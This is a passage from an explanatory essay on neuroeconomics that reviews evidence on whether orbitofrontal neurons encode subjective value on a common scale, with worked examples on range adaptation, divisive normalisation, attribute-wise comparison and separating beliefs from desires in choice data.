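These three variables explained the activity of the recorded cells better than many others the experimenters tried, including the difference between the two values and their sum. Which variables the neurons track may depend on the task. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a reward of a certain value, and found that many OFC neurons followed the difference between the two values when the second picture appeared.

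The cells that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded tracked goods rather than movements. A cell that encoded the offer value of apple juice responded the same way whether the juice was on the left or the right of the screen. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* that the cell's response also usually stayed the same when the alternative changed from grape juice to water. Both results make it less likely that the cells were only preparing an eye movement.

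### Where the numbers come from

A neuroscientist could not have found any of this from firing rates alone. The experimenters derived the value of 4.1 for a drop of water from the monkey's choices, then searched for cells whose firing matched it. Even then, they cannot read a cell's firing rate as a fixed amount of value.

Offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, describe firing rates that rise linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to the range. For example, if a cell always uses rates from 5 to 25 impulses a second, a juice worth 2 produces 15 impulses a second when values run from 0 to 4, but 9 when they run from 0 to 10. The monkey's preferences do not change with the range, so some later stage must correct for it, and an experimenter reading value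 from these cells would have to do the same. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, also found that when the juices on offer changed, cells that had followed the value of one juice became associated with another.

A further problem is that some value cells fire faster as value rises and others fire more slowly. One cell might fire at 5 + 2V impulses a second, where V is the value, and another at 25 − 2V. For a juice worth 4 the rates are 13 and 17, and for a juice worth 6 they are 17 and 13, so the two cells carry the same information in opposite directions. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, report that 53.8 per cent of the OFC cells in one set of monkey recordings had a positive relation to value, so the majority of cells would barely indicate whether faster firing means higher value.

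The sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe therefore applies to brain recordings too. If every value in the table were multiplied by −1, each regression would fit equally well, with its slope reversed. The experimenters rule out the reversal by assuming that a monkey chooses the juice it wants. This is hard to doubt for a thirsty animal offered two drinks, but it is an assumption about the monkey's choices rather than a property of the cells.

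### Human imaging

Experiments on people use money, snacks and other goods in place of juice. In some, a person chooses between a sum today and a larger sum later. A common formula for the subjective value of a delayed sum is A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k measures the person's impatience. If she is indifferent between 20 dollars today and 40 dollars in 30 days, her k is 1/30. By the formula, 60 dollars in 60 days is also worth 20 dollars to her today. To a more patient person with a k of 1/60, it is worth 30 dollars. The experimenter can then look for brain areas where activity follows these subjective values more closely than it follows the amounts or the delays.

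Another method is an auction. A hungry participant states the most she would pay for a snack, and a computer draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the snack at that price; otherwise she gets nothing. Her best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to her. If it is worth $2 and she bids $3, she may have to buy it for $2.50, and if she bids $1, she may miss the chance to buy it for $1.50. The review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in the human vmPFC tracks what people are willing to pay in such a task.

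Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review human experiments on many kinds of trade-off. Participants weighed money against food, delay or risk, the probability of an electric shock against the number of shocks, and, in hypothetical moral choices, the number of lives at risk against the likelihood of a successful rescue. In all of these experiments, activity in the medial or central OFC was related to subjective value. Finding this across such different choices has encouraged the idea that the brain values everything on one scale, though separate signals in neighbouring tissue could produce the same images.

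Monkey and human studies do not fully agree on where the value signal is. Most single-cell recordings in monkeys come from the central and lateral OFC, while meta-analyses of human imaging, which pool the results of many experiments, put the signal in the medial OFC and the adjoining vmPFC. These regions have different connections with the rest of the brain. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several explanations. The anatomy of the two species may not correspond exactly, and monkeys train for a long time before recording begins. The fMRI signal from the central OFC is often weak or distorted, so imaging may miss a value signal there. In the medial OFC, activity related to value may also reflect bodily responses such as arousal. Pessiglione and Daunizeau note that electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy recorded similar value signals in both the medial and the lateral OFC, which makes a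 deep difference between species less likely.

In human imaging, activity in these regions rises with value, even though some single cells fire more as value rises and others fire less. Pessiglione and Daunizeau explain this with a simulated network in which some units respond to features of an object and others combine those features into a value. The network's total activity rose with value, by about as much as in human data, when between 49.8 and 65.6 per cent of the units had a positive relation to value. A small imbalance between cells is therefore enough to give the whole region a positive signal. That signal is useful for comparing one person with another, but researchers learned its direction by asking people what they liked and watching what they chose.

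The signal is also weak. In the data that Pessiglione and Daunizeau used, the correlation between total OFC activity and subjective value was typically between 0.05 and 0.1. Squaring the correlation shows that value typically accounted for at most 1 per cent of the variation in activity. An experimenter can detect such a relation over many trials, but could not tell from one moment's activity how much a person wants a snack.

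### Adding current

Value cells might follow a decision that another part of the brain makes, as a speedometer follows a car's speed without controlling it. To test this, Ballesta and colleagues passed small electric currents through the OFC of monkeys while the animals made choices.

Their earlier experiments, published in 2020, tested a prediction that depends on range adaptation. Suppose the values of juice A run from 0 to 4 and those of juice B from 0 to 10, and the cells for both juices fire at 5 to 25 impulses a second. A cell for A then adds 5 impulses a second for each unit of value, and a cell for B adds 2. A current that adds 2 impulses a second to every cell raises the apparent value of A by 0.4 and that of B by 1, so the monkey should start to favour B, the juice with the wider range.

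With 50-microampere stimulation, the shift in the monkeys' choices over 96 sessions was correlated with the difference between the ranges of the two juices, at 0.34 or more. Because the electrode might simply have been closer to the cells for one of the juices, the experimenters also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions in which they kept the electrode position and the juices the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The bias tended to change with the ranges, and a general disturbance of the monkey's attention would not be expected to produce this pattern.

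The 2022 experiments separated the valuing of an offer from the comparison of two offers. The monkey saw the offers one after the other, so it could compare them only after the second appeared. The experimenters chose the amounts so that, for most first offers, the monkey would take each juice about half the time, which gave it little reason to decide early. In half of the free choices in each session, they stimulated the OFC with only 5 to 15 microamperes, a current that should hardly spread beyond it. Current during the first offer (49 sessions) had no effect on the steepness η. Current during the second offer (42 sessions) lowered η and left the relative value ρ unchanged, so the monkeys chose less consistently but their preferences stayed the same.

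Ballesta and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. The monkeys did not make more errors, respond more slowly, favour one side of the screen more often or repeat their last choice more often. The current probably did not disrupt eye-movement planning either, since the OFC of monkeys has no known signals for movement. The effect on consistency did not rise steadily with the current. It appeared at 15 microamperes and below, was absent at 25 and 50, and came back at 125. They speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells, upsetting a balance that comparison needs, and that the strongest disrupt cells and nearby fibres in cruder ways. They also accept that other areas may take part in comparing values.

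These results come from a few monkeys, and Padoa-Schioppa co-authored the main recording and stimulation studies. Still, a bias that changes with the range of the offers would be hard to explain if the cells only reflected a decision already made elsewhere.

### Silencing and removing the region

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between juices in varying amounts. They then inactivated the lateral orbital area, part of the rodent OFC, by using light to excite inhibitory cells, which shut down the cells around them. The relative value of the juices changed erratically, and the mice's choices became much more variable. The mice seem to have fallen back on simple habits, such as licking on one side or repeating their previous choice.

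Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of cells in mice as in monkeys, except that the mouse cells tracked offers by location instead of by juice type. They describe earlier work on rodents as conflicting. In some experiments, one group of OFC cells tracked the amount of food and another tracked the delay before it came, so no cell combined the two into a single economic value.

Lesion studies in monkeys suggest why experiments on the same region might disagree. In a standard test, a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between objects it has learned to associate with that food or another. Healthy monkeys tend to avoid the food they are tired of. In the studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, monkeys with damage to the central OFC do this much less, although they still become full and their basic food preferences are intact. They seem able to act on a settled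 preference but have trouble working out what a food is worth to them when something has changed.

This fits the proposal that animals need the OFC to make new choices but not to repeat practised ones, which would reconcile the conflicting results. The proposal is compatible with the stimulation experiments, in which a weak current disturbed the choices of trained monkeys that made about 400 choices in a session. Noise in a signal that the brain normally uses can spoil a choice, even if the brain could make that choice without the signal. Researchers also dispute whether OFC cells are better described as holding values or as predicting outcomes, and the lesion results are compatible with either description.

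### From features to value

Recording and stimulation have thus identified a quantity that varies with choice and, in some settings, helps to cause it, but neither shows how the brain arrives at that quantity. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) notes that nobody knows where the brain first computes the value of an offer. It reports that when monkeys chose between juices, some cells in this taste region represented the flavour, amount and subjective value of the chosen juice. Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that the OFC computes value. A brain region can detect the colour of an apple, but the apple's subjective value does not exist in the outside world, so some region has to construct it from features such as taste and healthiness.

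Suppose the cake-eater's brain scores cake 9 for taste and 1 for healthiness, and fruit 5 for taste and 9 for healthiness. If it gives taste a weight of 0.8 and healthiness a weight of 0.2, cake scores 7.4 overall and fruit 5.8, so she eats the cake. With equal weights, cake would score 5 and fruit 7. A neuroscientist who could measure the weights could predict what she would choose if the cake were less sweet or the fruit riper, and how much more weight she would have to give healthiness before she chose the fruit.

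He would still have to decide whether the weight of 0.2 reflects how much she cares about her health or whether tiredness has lowered it from 0.5 since that morning. The neurons that track the resulting value would fire the same way in either case, because experimenters fit the value scale to her choices.

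## Whether choice relies on a single scale of value

The scores of 7.4 for cake and 5.8 for fruit each combine taste and healthiness into one number. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this for everything it chooses between, putting food, money, company and rest on one scale of subjective value and picking the option with the highest value. If this scale exists, a neuroscientist who found it could read off how much of one good a person would give up for another.

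### The case for one scale

The main argument for a single scale starts from consistency. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and who therefore ought to prefer lobster to salmon, a property economists call transitivity. A diner with the first two preferences who chose salmon over lobster could not be following a single scale, because no numbers satisfy V(lobster) > V(steak) > V(salmon) > V(lobster). If a diner ranks every dish on the menu consistently, we can represent her preferences with numbers by assigning 1 to the dish she likes least, 2 to the next, and so on.

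Economists usually claim only that people choose as if they had a single scale of value. But Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, argue that a few brain areas, chiefly part of the vmPFC, appear to encode one. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, explain why neuroscientists expected this. If consistent choice requires a common scale, and the nervous system computes choices, then some part of it should represent value in the abstract.

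Imaging studies fit the common-currency hypothesis. Walasek and Brown (2023) reject it in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, but they acknowledge that activity in the vmPFC, OFC and striatum tracks the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity at the back of the vmPFC and OFC tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces.

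Recording from monkeys, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that a cell's response to one juice usually stays the same when the alternative changes, a property they call menu invariance. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory argues that this implies transitive choice. If the signal for each juice is fixed and the monkey takes the juice with the higher signal, then whenever it chooses A over B and B over C, it will also choose A over C.

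The second finding comes from *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), in which monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the animals consumed the rewards, one lost its appeal faster than the other, and their choices shifted accordingly. The responses of OFC neurons followed the shift, which would not have happened if the neurons signalled only which reward was coming.

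### Hayden and Niv's objections

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, define value as a single number that measures how much an option is worth, not just its rank. The number must apply to goods of every kind and must not depend on what else is on offer. They accept that the brain may calculate such a number when it has to, but deny that it normally chooses this way. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if she is thirsty and the car if she has to travel, without calculating a value for either.

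They also doubt that the known signals are values in this sense. A monkey pays more attention to the cue for a better juice and may act more vigorously to get the juice. A cell whose activity tracked attention, a planned movement or the vigour of a response would therefore also track subjective value. Experimenters can control for some of these factors, but subjective value is a summary of choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with it.

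Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. A monkey sees two cues that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, in a combination it has never seen, and the experimenter compares its neurons' response with their response to one cue that promises 0.2 millilitres. If the neurons encode value on a single scale, the two responses should match. The responses should also stay the same when the experimenter changes the monkey's preference without changing the reward, for instance by showing it one cue more often. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested novel combinations in this way. Passing would be evidence against attention and movement as explanations. But a neuron that tracked the volume of juice would also pass the first part, so the test would need combinations of different kinds of goods as well.

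Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from monkeys that were weighing costs against benefits. They found that value and choice lay along separate dimensions of the neurons' joint activity, so one weighted sum of the firing rates gave the value and another gave the choice. This makes it less likely that the value signal is only a trace of the decision, though the signal could still reflect attention.

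Studies of behaviour raise another objection. If all of a person's judgements came from one stored number, different ways of asking about her preferences should agree, and often they do not. She may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price to sell the ticket for the large one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic concluded that people construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than looking up a stored value. On this view, the cake-eater works out an exchange rate between pleasure and health each time, and the result depends partly on the question, so there is no fixed rate for an observer to discover.

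The last objection would apply even to perfect recordings. Suppose certain cells followed the woman's choices exactly. To show that these cells represent her values and not just her tendency to choose one thing over another, an experimenter would need a case in which she chooses one thing but values another more. But he measures value by her choices, so he could never identify such a case. Hayden and Niv call this the neuroeconomic relativity problem, because there is no outside reference frame for calibrating value. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument faces the same difficulty.

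### Choosing without values

One way to choose without values is to compare options on one feature at a time. Hayden and Niv cite the priority heuristic, in which the chooser moves on to the next feature only if the current one doesn't settle the choice. For example, a job-seeker might take the better-paid of two jobs if the salaries differ by more than £2,000, and otherwise take the one with the shorter commute.

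| Job | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £33,000 | 60 minutes |
| B | £31,500 | 40 minutes |
| C | £30,000 | 20 minutes |

She takes B over A and C over B because the salaries in each pair are close, so she chooses by commute. The salaries of A and C differ by £3,000, so she takes A for the higher pay. An observer could predict all her choices, but no set of values for the three jobs would produce them.

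Heuristics also explain people's choices well in the problem that inspired the idea of subjective value. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. This has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so every possible n adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. Yet people will not pay even 10 dollars to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the subjective value of money rises as its logarithm, which makes the game worth 2 dollars if we ignore the player's other wealth. According to Hayden and Niv, a value curve that fits people's choices in this game does not fit their other choices, and heuristic accounts match the data better.

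A learner can also learn to choose well without storing a value for each option. In the actor-critic algorithm, the critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, averaged over the actions the learner tends to take there. The actor stores how strongly the learner tends to take each action. That tendency rises when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted and falls when it brings less.

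Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, and a learner starts by pulling them equally often. The critic's estimate settles near the average, 2.25 drops. The first two levers then produce errors of −1.25 and −0.25, and the other two produce +0.75, so the learner shifts towards the third and fourth. The critic's estimate climbs towards 3, and small accidental differences between the two best levers grow until the learner always pulls the same one. The final tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These numbers don't show that the second lever delivers more than the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

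The algorithm still needs the reward to be a number. If the learner also wanted food and warmth, it would have to express them in the same units as juice to compute its errors. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense, though not one with the consistency that economists require. Learning a policy directly may therefore still require a common scale, but for rewards instead of options.

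In one experiment, participants learned which of two options was the better source of rewards, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They then chose between the worse option of the rewarding pair and the better option of the punishing pair, and tended to pick the one from the punishing pair. A learner who had stored a value for each option would have avoided it, so participants seem to have learned only which option to take within each pair.

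### The same good in different company

Context effects of this kind do not rule out values, because the brain might compute a value and then rescale it to the company it appears in. One such rule is divisive normalisation, which divides the value of each option by a constant s plus the sum of the values of all the options:

signal = V / (s + sum of all V)

Let s be 2 and let a slice of cake be worth 6 to the woman throughout.

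| On offer | Signal for the cake |
|---|---|
| Cake alone | 6 / (2 + 6) = 0.75 |
| Cake and an apple worth 2 | 6 / (2 + 6 + 2) = 0.60 |
| Cake and a pudding worth 12 | 6 / (2 + 6 + 12) = 0.30 |

She likes cake just as much as before, but the signal falls by more than half. A biscuit worth 3, offered alone, gives 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.60, the same as the cake beside the apple. A neuroscientist who treated the signal as a measure of stable preference would conclude that she likes the biscuit as much as the cake, and that she likes cake less whenever pudding is also on offer.

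The rule can also make choices less reliable. If the cake is worth 6 and a pear is worth 4, their signals are 0.50 and 0.33. Adding the pudding reduces them to 0.25 and 0.17. The cake still ranks above the pear because both signals have the same denominator, but the gap between them is half as large, so random noise will reverse the order more often.

An observer who knew s and had the signal for every option could undo the division and recover the values. The signals for the cake and the apple sum to 0.8, so their values must sum to 8, and the cake's share of that is 6. But the observer would need to know every option the woman had in mind, including any she couldn't see, such as a pudding in the refrigerator.

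Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, cite reports of divisive normalisation in the medial OFC and in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a region of the parietal lobe that helps to direct the eyes. In the medial OFC it was much weaker when the monkey had to take one particular option. Hayden and Niv point out that the first OFC cells that seemed to encode value responded weakly to a reward beside a better one and strongly to the same reward beside a worse one. They think the simplest interpretation is that the cells express a preference between the options present. If so, the signal reflects a comparison already made and cannot be the value that went into it.

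Menu invariance is evidence against this for at least some cells. If the cells Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded had followed the formula, replacing grape juice with water of a different worth would have changed their response to apple juice. The cells adapt more slowly to the range of values on offer, so within a session this adaptation would leave the signal for cake the same whether an apple or a pudding was beside it.

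The conflicting results may partly reflect where and when experimenters record. *Neuronal representations of value* contrasts OFC cells, whose value signals do not change with the menu, with parietal neurons, which respond to the value of a particular location or action. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus* reports that, in this midbrain structure that controls eye movements, the signal for an item's value varied with the menu just after a monkey looked at the item, but the menu had no detectable effect shortly before the reward came. Hayden and Niv judge that most findings favour signals that depend on the alternatives.

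### Comparing one attribute at a time

Perkins and Rich asked whether OFC neurons compute the value of whole options before a choice. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability of being delivered, with five levels of each. Each drink was represented by two coloured bars, one for sweetness and one for probability, and the height of each bar showed the level. In some colours a taller bar meant a better drink, and in others a worse one. The experimenters tracked the monkeys' eyes and recorded 322 neurons over 73 sessions, which averaged more than 1,000 trials each.

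When one drink was better in both respects, the monkeys made more errors if the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules. Opposite rules within a single drink made no difference. We would expect this if they were comparing sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability. Their gaze also moved more often between bars of the same type than between the two bars of one drink.

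The neurons showed a similar pattern. At any moment, only about 10 per cent tracked both attributes of the chosen drink as an overall value signal would, while 20 to 30 per cent tracked a single attribute. About 200 milliseconds after a monkey looked at a bar showing one attribute of a drink, firing tended to rise with the level of that attribute and fall with its level in the other drink. The more strongly a cell responded to the bar in view, the more strongly it tended to respond in the opposite direction to the other drink's matching bar, with correlations of −0.47 for sweetness and −0.86 for probability. When the monkey looked at the matching bar, the effects of the two bars changed sign.

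The effects were modest, and no more than 10 per cent of neurons encoded a given attribute in this gaze-dependent way at any one time. Perkins and Rich found some signs that cells combined the attributes of the chosen drink late in the trial, perhaps to represent the outcome the monkey expected. They leave open whether choices between options with no attribute in common require an overall value, and they think there is stronger evidence that the vmPFC compares such values.

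Comparing options one attribute at a time can still involve exchange rates between attributes. With weights of 0.8 for taste and 0.2 for healthiness, the cake's overall value exceeds the fruit's by 7.4 − 5.8 = 1.6. Compared attribute by attribute, the cake gains 0.8 × (9 − 5) = 3.2 on taste and loses 0.2 × (9 − 1) = 1.6 on healthiness, so it is again ahead by 1.6. The two procedures always lead to the same choice, and an additive rule of this kind fitted the monkeys' behaviour better than one that multiplied sweetness by probability. A brain that worked attribute by attribute might contain no cell whose firing followed the overall value of the cake, but its weights would still determine how much taste makes up for a given loss of healthiness.

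### Goods without a common measure

Walasek and Brown deny that such weights exist in general. They argue that people can compare options only by a "covering value", a standard that applies in a particular context. Suppose a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often others cite her research) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If only research matters, or only teaching, the choice is easy. If both matter, then in their view nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching, because no higher scale of academic quality includes both.

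People in this position can use one covering value and ignore the other, or count how many standards each option wins on. Both methods use only rankings, which can lead to inconsistent choices. Walasek and Brown describe three apartments ranked on seven attributes. The first comes top on three attributes and the others on two each, so the first wins. If the second apartment becomes unavailable, the third beats the first on four of the seven attributes, so the chooser now prefers the third, although neither apartment has changed. Walasek and Brown connect this to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, treating the attributes as voters.

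The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs between very different goods are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. Walasek and Brown reply that people can make such decisions using rules that involve no trade-off. But the woman might well hesitate if the risk were one in two, so a rule that explained her choices would need to include the size of the risk. If the rule set a limit on the risk of miscarriage she would accept for each degree of danger to herself, those limits would amount to a rough exchange rate between the two risks.

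Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that people do not use a single scale of value, but they argue that inconsistent choices are least surprising on their view. Their objection to inferring such a scale from brain imaging is stronger. A person can choose between options by looking only at the attribute on which the options differ most, and in many two-way choices this rule makes nearly the same predictions as a theory of value. Brain activity can therefore correlate with subjective value even in someone who never computes it. Critics reply that the rule cannot handle unlike goods, because it has to compare how much attributes vary when they are measured in different units.

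### Replies from the defenders of value

Pessiglione and Daunizeau begin by noting that people can rate how much they like a single painting. Relative preferences do not explain this ability, because with no alternative present, the rating requires a position on a scale. Hayden and Niv could reply that the request for a rating prompted the brain to construct a value. But value signals have also appeared in the OFC when people were judging something other than how much they liked an item, such as the age of a building. Some experiments have failed to find these automatic signals.

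Pessiglione and Daunizeau's simulated network turns features of any kind into a value for an object. They extended it to hold the values of two options at once, the current one and the previous one, and then deleted some of the units that combine features. When they removed more than 70 per cent of these units, the network's preferences among three options were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance. People with damage to the OFC also make more intransitive choices. The simulation shows that a brain with a value scale could produce this pattern, but it cannot show that the brain has one, because Pessiglione and Daunizeau built the scale into the network. They also report that pleasant background music raises people's ratings of a painting by shifting OFC activity before the painting appears. So even if the brain has a value scale, a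 value read from it may depend partly on the music.

Padoa-Schioppa's group makes the stronger claim that value is a real quantity. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) admit that the concept has been circular, because people supposedly choose what they value most, yet we learn what they value only from their choices. They argue that recordings resolve this circularity, because firing rates vary linearly with the values inferred from behaviour. Electrical stimulation of the same region also changes choices.

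Shi and colleagues studied a bias in monkeys, which tend to favour the second of two juices offered one after the other. Behaviour alone does not show whether a juice is worth more to a monkey when it comes second, or whether the monkey values it the same and compares the two poorly. Across 241 sessions, the researchers found no trace of the bias in the cells that encode the value of each offer. It emerged later, during the comparison, and they conclude that it reduced the value the monkeys obtained.

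This is the kind of result the common-currency hypothesis should make possible, because it uses neural recordings to identify a mistake that behaviour cannot reveal. It assumes that offer value cells measure what the monkey wants and that later stages carry out that preference. Shi and colleagues have good reasons for this assumption, since these cells track the juice's value across many kinds of offer. But someone who thought the monkey simply likes to take whichever offer came last could accept every recording and deny that there was a mistake.

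The brain may also represent value outside the OFC. Stott and Redish note that researchers have found value-related signals in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and even the primary visual cortex. In both monkeys and rats, the signal in the ventral striatum came before the one in the frontal lobes. Some of these signals may only direct attention towards valuable things, but others may belong to separate decision systems that calculate value in different ways. Nobody yet knows whether these systems always rank options the same way. If they don't, the woman's brain could contain one scale that puts cake first and another that puts fruit first.

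## Telling beliefs from desires in brain data

Even if the brain valued everything on one scale, a high value signal would not show whether a person strongly wanted an outcome or thought it likely. Someone may buy a lottery ticket because she badly wants to be rich or because she overestimates her chances of winning. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, she multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The activity of a neuron that tracks this total therefore combines her beliefs and desires.

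### One choice, two explanations

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and she puts the probability of rain at 0.25. The umbrella is worth 8 to her in rain and −1 on a dry day, when it is a nuisance. Going without is worth −8 in rain and 2 when dry. The expected values are:

Umbrella: 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × (−1) = 1.25
No umbrella: 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 2 = −0.5

Now suppose instead that she thinks rain as likely as not. Multiply everything that can happen to her in rain by 0.5, and everything that can happen on a dry day by 1.5:

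Umbrella: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 1.25
No umbrella: 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5

The first woman thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. The second thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and minds getting wet less. They make the same choice here, and still would if we added a raincoat or a taxi to their options, because the multipliers that offset their different beliefs apply to every outcome in the same weather. A neuron that fired in proportion to expected value would fire identically in both women.

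Different probabilities can explain the same choices if the utilities change to match, as long as all the probabilities are above zero. Replacing a state's probability p with q and multiplying the utilities in that state by p/q leaves expected utility unchanged, since q × (p/q) × u = p × u. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses this to show that choices identify a person's probabilities and utilities only as a pair. Economists usually separate them by assuming that a given payoff is worth the same in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls this assumption a convention, because it has no consequences for choice.

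Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that the convention of treating money as worth the same in every outcome can be arbitrary, because the inferred probability can depend on the currency. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning 100 euros if a law passes and winning 100 euros if it fails. An observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same to her either way infers that she gives the law a one-half probability of passing. If a euro will buy one dollar if the law passes and half a dollar if it fails, she is also indifferent between winning 100 dollars if it passes and 50 dollars if it fails. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way then infers a probability of one third.

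### Measuring beliefs separately

For some events, the convention is plainly false. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose paralysed husband may recover, and who values extra money more if he does. In a 2023 draft, Tsakas supposes that she is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think that he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he is well, she must think that the chance is about 82 per cent.

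With an independent measure of her beliefs, we could tell which is right, and her choices would then show what money is worth to her in each case. One way to get this measure is to ask her. Karni (2003), in *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities*, combines a person's actual choices with her introspective preferences between hypothetical lotteries, and proves that the resulting probabilities represent her beliefs. This requires trusting what she reports about situations she has never faced.

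Tsakas instead uses bets on something in which she has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a trial that gives him either a drug or a placebo, each with probability one half, and nobody tells his wife which. She can bet on which he received, on the condition that the bet is void unless he recovers. Every payoff then comes in the same state, so the extra worth of money in that state cancels out. A similar bet can apply only if he stays paralysed. Say her bets show that she would put the probability that he had the drug at 0.6 if he recovered and at 0.2 if he did not. If x is her probability of recovery, then

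0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.5

so x is 0.75. By Bayes' rule, she gives him a 90 per cent chance with the drug and 60 per cent with the placebo, and the second figure is what she would have believed without the trial. The method still assumes that she does not care about the drug for its own sake once she knows how he is. Tsakas argues that this is much easier to defend than assuming that she does not care whether he recovers.

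A forecast might let an experimenter use brain recordings to tell beliefs from desires. Suppose the umbrella woman hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. If she started with a 0.25 probability of rain, she moves to 0.5, and the gap in expected value between taking the umbrella and leaving it grows from 1.75 to 6.5. If she started at 0.5, she moves to 0.75, and the same gap grows only to about 4.9. Her choice is the same in both cases, but a neural signal of expected value would differ. The experimenter must assume, however, that the cells keep the same scale before and after the forecast, although cells in the OFC adapt to the range of values on offer. He must also assume that she updates correctly on the forecast, because a woman who started at 0.25 but moved only to 0.41 would show about the same gap as the woman who started at 0.5.

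He might instead look for a signal of probability alone, and calibrate it on events that do not matter to her, such as a coin toss nobody has bet on. He would then need reason to think the signal works the same way when she cares about the result. Tsakas cites evidence that people overestimate their own skill and the chances of political events they want to happen, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

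### Value or prediction in the orbitofrontal cortex

Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about the OFC. Padoa-Schioppa's group holds that the region computes the value of options so that an animal can choose between them. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that it holds a map of the task, which represents the animal's current situation and what is likely to follow from it. On their account, value is one of the things that can be worked out from the map. If they are right, what the region represents is closer to a belief, like the woman's weather forecast, than to a desire, like her dislike of getting wet.

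The recordings and stimulation experiments in monkeys are the best evidence for the value account. Another kind of experiment shows that the signals do not simply reflect how much is at stake. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* reviews work in which cues signaled both a possible reward and a possible penalty. OFC neurons fired most when the reward was large and the penalty small, and least when the penalty was large and the reward small. If they had tracked the animal's general motivation, a large penalty should have excited them too.

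Zhou and colleagues reply that researchers have found value signals almost everywhere they have looked, including the cerebellum, and that OFC cells also respond to places, rules and the animal's confidence. They give more weight to experiments in which the situation changes but the value does not. In one, people saw overlaid pictures of a face and a house and judged the age of one of them, switching to the other whenever the age changed, so they had to remember which category applied and what had come before. Researchers could tell from OFC activity which of 16 such situations a person was in. In another, rats followed two alternating sequences of odours that offered the same rewards at each step and had the same odours in the middle. OFC activity differed between the sequences even where the odour and reward were identical.

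A cell might also respond to an outcome's flavour regardless of its value. *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to ‘valueless’ Pavlovian cues during unblocking* reports that orbitofrontal neurons in rats learned to respond to a cue that predicted a change in flavour but not in value, as well as to one that predicted more reward.

Sensory preconditioning is the hardest result for a pure value account to explain. An experimenter repeatedly presents two neutral cues together, say a tone followed by a light, with no reward. Later, food follows the light. A normal rat then expects food when it hears the tone, although the tone has never come with food. When experimenters silenced the orbitofrontal cortex during the first stage, rats did not make this inference. That stage involved no value to compute, so the region seems to have been needed to learn that one cue follows the other.

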